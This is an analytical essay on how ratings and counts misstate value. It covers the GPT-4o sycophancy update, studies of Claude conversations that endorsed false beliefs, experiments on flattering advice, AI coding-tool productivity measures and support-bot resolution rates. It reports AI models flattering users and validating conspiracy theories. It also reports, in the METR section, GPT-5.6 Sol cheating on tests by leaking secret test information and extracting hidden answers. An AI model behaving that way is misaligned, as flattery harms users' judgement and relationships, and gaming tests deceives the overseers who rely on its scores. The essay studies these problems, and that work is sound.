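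Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose 60% of users prefer an answer that agrees with them and 40% prefer one that challenges them. The agreeable answer's reward score is only about 0.4 higher, but it is consistently higher, so training keeps pushing the assistant towards that answer. Unless something else limits this, nearly all users will eventually get the agreeable answer, including the 40% who prefer to be challenged.

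Users also often rate advice before they know how it turns out. Suppose a woman is furious with her sister and asks an assistant what to do. It agrees that the sister behaved badly and drafts a cutting message. The woman gives the answer a thumbs-up on Monday and sends the message on Tuesday, and by Friday her sister has stopped speaking to her. The training data include the thumbs-up but not what happened afterward. Advice to sleep on it might have served her better and earned a lower rating. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because other users also rate answers too early.

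A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also applies to a single answer, while people usually care about a whole task. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016) studied voice-controlled assistants of the Cortana and Siri generation. They reported that completing the task was very important to satisfaction when people made a phone call, but that effort was the key factor when they planned a night out. An assistant could find a restaurant, a film and a taxi, completing all three requests, and still annoy a user who had to repeat the date each time. The study also found that satisfaction with a task could not be reduced to satisfaction with its separate queries. A developer who averages the ratings of single answers could therefore misjudge how well the assistant helped. Even satisfaction with the whole planning task does not measure whether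 the evening went well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

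ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The new signal was a reasonable addition because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

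For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Two new signals, each with 30% of the total weight, both score the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Signals in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| Main signal and one new signal | **0.74** | 0.62 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.68 | **0.74** |

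A team that tested each new signal separately would find that the frank answer still won, and would have no warning about the combination.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither of its accounts reports a test of the thumbs signal on its own. In the first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it was more cautious and blamed several changes. It also said ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

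#### Why OpenAI released it

Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

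The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Good ratings in the test would mostly confirm that the training had worked. OpenAI needed a measure it hadn't used in training to find out whether the answers were also better for users.

OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this model felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, partly because some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed the vague unease of a few experts against favourable numbers, and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

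OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. It then monitored use of the model, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback probably helped cause the problem, and it also helped expose it. Both are possible because a person can enjoy one flattering answer but object when she notices that every answer flatters her.

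OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let volunteers try models early, and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. The two accounts came too early to show whether these plans worked. OpenAI also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this use a primary focus.

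### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Personal advice was also the riskiest area in a study led by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

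A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. If Claude confirmed a delusion, for instance, they counted a severe potential to distort beliefs, whether or not the user was convinced. They called distortion *actualised* only when the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret about sending a message that Claude wrote.

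Claude models classified the conversations on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). On a set that people had also labelled, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard with only four levels, so the figures below are rough.

| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
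| Actualised distortion of beliefs | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised distortion of actions | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

No actualised distortion of value judgements was detected in this sample. The measured rates of actualised problems are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to tell the assistant. Although conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them.

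#### How users rated these conversations

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions, and was consistent across subjects.

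When distortion was actualised, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't their own.

The data compare different conversations and don't include the same user's ratings before and after acting on such advice, so they might suggest, but can't establish, that people like the advice at first and rate it lower later. The ratings are also low partly because the classifier tended to select unhappy users, since regret was one of the signs it used to identify distorted actions and value judgements.

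The regrets are more informative. People sent partners, relatives and exes messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that the words weren't theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories.

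The researchers also found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during the year, rising sharply around June 2025. They couldn't identify the cause. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

High ratings don't necessarily make a trained assistant worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write prompts that invited disempowering answers, kept 360 of them, and generated 32 answers to each. They then applied best-of-*n* selection, as in the reward-model experiments. Stricter selection didn't change the share of disempowering answers by much. The preference model evidently lacked the strong preference for such answers that users' thumbs ratings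 suggested, but it didn't correct for that preference either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so this is weak evidence about how training affects everyday conversations.

### Experiments on flattering advice

Researchers can measure the effects of flattery more directly by randomly choosing who receives it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common flattery was and found that, across 11 models, assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes one case, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up, while the top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home if there are no bins.

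The researchers also collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the assistants sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers had chosen only posts that readers condemned. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, say they tested the models between March and August 2025, so current assistants may differ.

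Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or condemned it. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. One version of the assistant had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite.

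| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | First dilemma experiment | Second dilemma experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Willingness to repair meant agreeing that one should apologise, do something to improve matters or change one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma, and 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

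In the live chat, people who got approval trusted the assistant's ability 8% more and its integrity 9% more. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the second dilemma experiment, participants who were told a person had written the reply rated it higher than those who were told an AI had, but it changed both groups' judgement of the conflict by about the same amount.

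The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments and had the smallest effects on judgement. On the seven-point scale, willingness to repair differed by about half a point, compared with one and a half in the first dilemma experiment. People discussing their own quarrels probably had firmer opinions than people who had just read about a stranger's.

A more serious limitation, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap in willingness to apologise came from flattery lowering it and how much from criticism raising it. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. This limitation matters less for ratings, because an assistant that approves gets better ratings than one that condemns, and a small, consistent lead is enough to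 influence training.

### Whether users or researchers are right about the harm

One can reasonably argue that the users are right about these answers and the researchers are wrong. A user knows the history of her marriage, while the classifier processes only a single transcript. Someone who asks for the exact wording of an email may be writing in her third language. Someone with a violent partner may need to hear plainly that he is abusive, and an assistant that kept asking about her values would not help her much. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser isn't always a problem, which is one reason they mostly report the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

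The argument applies to the flattery experiments too. In the live chats, only the participant had first-hand knowledge of the conflict, and the disapproving assistant condemned her without knowing whether she was at fault. Someone who apologises too readily might benefit from becoming less willing to apologise. In the dilemmas, Reddit readers had at least agreed that the person was wrong, but they had heard only one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this community's norms may be biased, though they got similar results when they used other people's judgements to measure how often assistants flatter.

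How much the argument weakens each finding depends on how far the users themselves supplied the evidence of harm.

| Finding | What users did or said | What someone else had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| People rate potentially disempowering conversations highly | They pressed thumbs-up | That the conversation could harm them |
| Some people act against their values | They often expressed regret later | That their words amounted to regret |
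| Some people adopt false beliefs | They said they believed them, and some acted on them | That the beliefs were false |
| Approval makes people less willing than disapproval to repair a conflict | They stated intentions and wrote messages | That repair was the better course |
| The GPT-4o update was a mistake | They gave feedback after release | That the behaviour fell short of OpenAI's standards |

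Regret is the hardest evidence to dismiss because it is the user's own judgment once she knows more. But it is rare in the data, and it can be mistaken. For example, someone who leaves a bad partner may regret it a week later because she misses him.

When users hold a false belief, their approval of an assistant's answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. A man convinced that his colleagues are spying on him will probably be satisfied with an assistant that agrees, but his satisfaction isn't evidence that they are spying.

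Most of the flagged conversations fall into neither group. The classifier found a moderate or severe potential for harm in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but it is unknown how many of those users would agree on reflection. The studies therefore give good reason to think that quick ratings are poor at separating helpful advice from flattery, but they are less convincing on how often flattery does lasting harm.

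### Asking again later

The obvious remedy is to ask people again once they have seen the consequences. Both research groups recommended steps toward this in 2026. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on long-term outcomes for users and having assistants check in with people periodically. Cheng and colleagues want developers to consider long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

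A developer could, for example, ask a random sample of users a week later whether they took the advice and whether they would want the same answer again. The woman who gave a thumbs-up on Monday would probably answer "no" by then. The developer could then train a model to predict users' replies from the original conversation and use the predictions as a reward signal, much as YouTube did with its viewer surveys.

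Many people won't reply to a request for a delayed rating, and those who had the worst experience may have stopped using the assistant. A single rating a week after a conversation with a hundred answers wouldn't show which answers mattered. Delayed ratings would also miss most users who adopted false beliefs, because those users would probably still be pleased. To catch those cases, a developer would have to check whether the answers were true.

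Researchers can also measure people's wellbeing directly. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, on the psychological effects of sustained conversation with AI. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing, although participants in the Luettgau trial readily followed the personal advice they received.

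## Counts of finished work in productivity software

The software people use at work can count what they finish, whereas AI assistants have to ask users for ratings. A project tracker counts the tasks that staff close, and a helpdesk counts the customer problems, or tickets, that staff mark resolved. Programmers' software counts work at more stages. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a *commit*, then submits one or more commits for colleagues to review in a *pull request*. If they approve, someone merges the changes into the main code, and eventually the company issues a release that customers can use.

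A merged change is better evidence of work than a ticked reminder, because the product has changed. But finished items vary widely in size and value, and people whose managers judge them by the count often decide for themselves what makes up one item.

### Four ways to finish more items

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week. She normally does 16 easy tasks, which take an hour each and are worth 1 unit to her company, and 4 hard tasks, which take five hours each and are worth 8. She spends the last four hours checking her work. These invented figures show what happens if she changes her habits:

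| What the engineer does | Items closed | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Works as usual | 20 | 48 |
| Splits each hard task into five items | 36 | 48 |
| Does only easy tasks | 36 | 36 |
| Closes each hard task two hours early, and half of them don't work | 28 | 40 |
| Leaves the checking to a colleague, who loses four hours of easy tasks | 24 | 48 |

All of these can be sensible. Small changes are easier to review, so splitting a large one is often good practice. Doing easy tasks first makes sense if they are worth more per hour. Here a hard task is worth 1.6 units an hour, but if it were worth only 4 units in total, switching to easy tasks would raise the value as well as the count. As in the effort-splitting model, the harm depends on the value of the work she gives up.

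In the last row, the engineer's output rises by four units and her colleague's falls by four. A manager who looks only at her count would see an improvement, even though the company's total output stayed the same.

### Emergency physicians and easier patients

People may choose easier work even when the stakes are high. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2020) examines six years of data from a hospital emergency department. As physicians' workload increased, they became more likely to choose easier patients, a pattern the paper calls *task completion preference*.

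Physicians who chose easier patients got through more patients in a shift. But easy patients take less time, so a raw count favours physicians who see more of them. For example, a physician who treats twelve sprains has a higher count than one who treats six sprains and three patients with chest pain, though the second may have done more work. When the researchers adjusted for the complexity of the cases, physicians who preferred easy patients had lower throughput. Their speed also improved less with experience.

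An earlier version, by KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), described the habit as one that brought a short-term gain but slowed work and reduced revenue in the long term. The published analysis is less favourable, because much of the apparent short-term gain came from counting easy and hard patients equally. A department that tracked only patients per shift would miss both this and the slower learning.

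In laboratory experiments, the researchers found that people under a heavy load turned to easier tasks partly because they were tired and partly because finishing something gave them a sense of progress. This suggests that people do this even without a bonus or a target. The hospital evidence is observational and comes from one department, so other features of busy shifts may explain part of the pattern. In 2025, Harvard revoked the tenure of one co-author, Francesca Gino, after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies this. Independent replication would therefore be useful, especially of the laboratory experiments.

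### Three measurements of AI coding tools

AI tools have made code much easier to produce, and researchers have measured the effect at different stages of software development. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a company that had set a target for merged pull requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on two experiments that timed developers with and without AI.

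| Study | Measure | Result with AI | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times the earlier level | The value of the extra code |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | Up 180% | Whether the code reached users |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | Up 30% | How much each release contained |
| METR, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer | Tasks people take on only because they have AI |
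| METR, from August 2025 | Time per task, returning developers | 18% shorter, but possibly no change | Tasks developers refused to do without AI |

#### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company gave researchers He and colleagues records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

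In early 2025, developers active in a given month wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own metric rose more, to 2.31 times its earlier level. It counted merged pull requests and included engineers who had produced none that month.

Other changes at the company could have caused some of this rise, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate was that developers produced 1.46 times their earlier output at April 2026 levels of AI use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave a smaller average effect that could be due to chance, though the researchers think those methods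 understate a gain that grows with use.

Since everyone knew the target, the researchers looked for signs that developers were gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, whereas splitting work into more pieces should have made pull requests smaller. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The gain began when each developer adopted AI, and little changed when the company announced the target.

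This is good evidence against crude splitting of tasks into more pull requests, but the check on size is weaker because AI makes long code quick to write. A task that took 60 lines by hand might take 120 with AI, and a developer could split those into two pull requests that are each as long as the original. The rise in bug fixes is also hard to interpret, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They describe their checks as evidence against gaming and say that the checks don't show the value of the added code.

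#### More code for fewer eyes

Much of the burden fell on the company's code reviewers. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

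The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality here because reviewers decide what to merge, and they were checking less. Reverts are better evidence because badly broken code should cause trouble no matter who approved it. Since their share did not rise, a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, but reverts don't capture code that works now and will be hard to change later.

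Much AI-written code in public projects also has no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. The people who maintain a project may have read some without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

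#### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer and colleagues measured what happened at each stage between writing code and releasing it. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone. Adopting all three had these combined effects:

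| Stage | Output, as a multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that judged the tools by lines of code would see a seventeenfold gain, but its customers would see 30% more releases. The researchers attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between code and this human work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output depends on code *C* and human work *H* as follows:

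output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and the work of reviewing and releasing it both start at 1 and only code doubles, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because someone still has to review and release it. The researchers' model has several stages like this in a row.

Releases are also an imperfect measure. A developer who puts five improvements into one release adds only one to the count, so the 30% figure may be too low. It may also be too high, because people often adopt a tool just as they become busier. To estimate this effect, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that its adopters' commits were still 23% higher months later. A bias of that size is small compared with the 180% rise in commits, but it makes the 30% rise in releases less certain. The bias in releases could be smaller, though,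 because the Docker figure is for commits.

The researchers then looked for the new software in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may need longer to discover them.

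This doesn't contradict the findings of He and colleagues, whose company sells software to businesses. The app stores mostly leave out that market. Both studies found that people became the bottleneck once code was easy to produce. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests that companies move resources towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

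#### Timing tasks with and without AI

Timing people avoids some problems of counting their output. METR's first experiment, in early 2025, had 16 experienced developers list tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Since the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work they did with it into more pieces.

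Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, so they were wrong about the direction of the effect and off by roughly 40 percentage points.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for those ten (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new participants (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

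METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. More developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Developers therefore kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the comparison, a selection problem similar to the physicians' preference for easy patients. Some also ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

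METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is good evidence about the tools and developers in the first experiment, but weak evidence about current tools.

Even an accurate measure of time can mislead about value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week, but she would never have thought the dashboard worth a week of work.

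These figures are still people's own estimates. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Ranking staff by their AI use

Some employers have made AI use a condition of the job. He et al. cite Shopify, which told all employees it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted the tools. Ranking staff by AI use would measure something further from the outcome than any count of pull requests, because AI use is an input to the work.

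Such a ranking might use each person's spending on *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose to only 1.7 times their earlier level, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

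Heavy AI users did submit more pull requests, so the ranking has some basis. But people with more work may also use more AI, so a high rank wouldn't show that AI made them productive. Engineers could also raise their rank very easily by asking an agent to do the same task five times and discarding four of the results, whereas a pull request counts as merged only after someone accepts it. Usage figures seem more useful for finding people who need training or access to the tools than for deciding who does good work.

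### Code that passes tests

Developers often judge whether an AI coding agent has finished a task with automated tests, which run the agent's code and check its results. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, an agent gets credit for a problem if its code passes the project's tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared this standard with the judgement of people who maintain such projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told where they came from. METR concluded that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the original problem.

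Maintainers also rejected some human-written changes. They accepted only 68% of the 47 that METR gave them, all of which the projects had already merged. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score was still about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

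METR doesn't interpret this as a permanent limit on AI. The models were from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt, while a human developer could usually respond to comments and try again. Tests can also reject valid changes. OpenAI warns that a project's tests can be too strict for a benchmark because people wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem, but the sample is small.

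#### Cheating and the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, software tasks of different lengths to estimate its *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. In one case, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

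The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeded within the rules, but this may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to pass by any means. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

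METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Support cases that close when the customer goes quiet

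A customer-service bot can close a case without anyone checking whether the bot solved the problem. Intercom, which sells a bot called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer indicates that the last answer helped (a *confirmed* resolution) or leaves without asking for more help (an *assumed* resolution). Businesses pay Intercom 99 cents for either kind, according to Stripe, which handles the billing.

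Silence can mean that the customer is satisfied or that she has given up. Suppose 100 customers contact a bot, with these invented results:

| What the customer does | Customers | Bot's record | Did the bot solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the answer helped | 15 | Resolved | Yes |
| Gets the answer and leaves | 30 | Resolved | Yes |
| Gives up and leaves | 12 | Resolved | No |
| Leaves and phones the company instead | 8 | Resolved | No |
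| Asks the bot for a person | 35 | Not resolved | No |

The resolution rate is 65%, but the bot solved only 45% of the problems. If the company then made it harder to reach a person and ten more customers gave up, the rate would rise to 75% even though the bot had solved no more problems. Counting only confirmed resolutions would give too low a figure, because most people don't write back after a bot helps them. It would include only 15 of the 45 problems the bot solved.

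Zendesk, another maker of support software, counts a messaging bot's conversation as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity, but only if an AI system also judges that the answer was relevant (*About automated resolutions for AI agents*). That should exclude some useless answers, but a relevant answer can still fail to solve the problem. For example, a customer might follow the right instructions for resetting a router and find that it still doesn't work.

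Fin's users have noticed the weakness of assumed resolutions. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on Intercom's forum, reported that Fin had marked 16 of 40 tickets as resolved over four weeks. The post also noted that Intercom had stopped charging for a resolution if the customer later replied. This corrects the bill when the customer returns to the same conversation, but probably not when the customer phones instead.

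A later request, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), asked Intercom to measure how often customers come back after an assumed resolution, and the forum now marks it as "Released". It noted that even a confirmed resolution can be premature, because a customer may thank the bot and later discover that the fix didn't work. Another forum thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, discusses bots that issue refunds or cancel subscriptions. A customer may leave happy because the bot promised a refund, even if the payment system never sends it, so one user recommended checking such cases against the billing records. These posts explain how the count can be wrong, but a few users' experiences can't show how often it is.

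Charging per resolution gives Intercom a reason to make Fin better, because it earns nothing when a customer asks for a person. It also gives Intercom a reason to count a customer's silence as a resolution. Businesses that compare bots need to check how each vendor defines a resolution, since a bot with a 60% resolution rate may solve fewer problems than one with a 50% rate and a stricter definition.

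## What users value and how surveys measure it

A customer can confirm that her router works again, but nobody can check in the same way whether an hour of video was worth watching. People who say a feed should serve "what users value" may mean any of four things, which can conflict even for one person on one evening.

Suppose Maya opens a video app at ten on Sunday night, planning to watch for 15 minutes, but watches clips about house renovation until eleven. Partway through, the app asks whether she wants more videos like these, and she taps "yes". On Monday she wishes she had stopped after 15 minutes.

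| What a company could measure | Maya's evening | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices made** | She kept watching for an hour | The app's log |
| **Stated preference** | She said she wanted more of these videos | A prompt in the feed |
| **Considered preference** | On reflection, she would have stopped after 15 minutes | A question the next day |
| **Wellbeing** | The videos calmed her after an argument, but she lost an hour's sleep | Repeated questions about mood, sleep and satisfaction with life |

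Here the choice and the answer to the prompt agree, but both conflict with Monday's verdict. Other combinations are possible. Maya might tell the app that she wants Spanish lessons and then skip every one. She might say that 15 minutes is her limit because it sounds respectable, then decide on reflection that half an hour is fine. She might watch a documentary about a famine, feel miserable for two days and still be glad she watched it, in which case her considered preference conflicts with her mood.

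None of the four measures value directly. Maya's choices depended on what the app offered and on autoplay. Her answer to the prompt depended on its wording. Her considered preference is what she would endorse with enough time and information, but her verdict on Monday was just another statement, made while she was tired. Wellbeing is closest to what many people think matters in the end, but it also depends on her job, health and family, so the effect of one app is hard to isolate.

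A company can still learn a lot by checking whether the four agree. If Maya keeps choosing renovation clips, says she wants them, is glad the next day and sleeps well, the company has little to worry about.

### Reliable and valid questions

A survey question is *reliable* if a person gives about the same answer each time, as long as nothing relevant has changed. It is *valid* if the answers reflect what the team means to measure.

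Suppose users rate videos from 1 to 5, and half the variance in their ratings comes from passing influences such as a bad day or a slip of the thumb. The reliability is then 0.5, and the ratings' expected correlation with anything else can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. A question can also be reliable but invalid, for example if users consistently give the polite answer rather than their real opinion.

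Collecting more answers fixes poor reliability but not poor validity. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 10,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.01 points. But if politeness adds 0.3 points to every answer, it also adds 0.3 points to the average, however many people reply. As with ticked reminders, the bias cancels out in a comparison of two versions only if both versions affect people's answering habits equally.

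The handbook *Standards for educational and psychological testing* lists five kinds of evidence for validity. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied them to recommender systems. For a question such as "Was this video worth your time?", a team could make these checks:

| Kind of evidence | What the team could check |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the question covers everything the team means by value. A question about one video leaves out whether the whole evening was too long. |
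| Thought processes | What people have in mind when they answer, which the team can learn by having some of them think aloud. |
| Internal structure | Whether the results fit together as expected. Videos that people finish and share should usually score higher than those they skip. |
| Relations with other measures | Whether the answers predict something separate, such as regret the next day. |
| Consequences | Whether fewer people complain or leave once the team ranks videos by the answers. |

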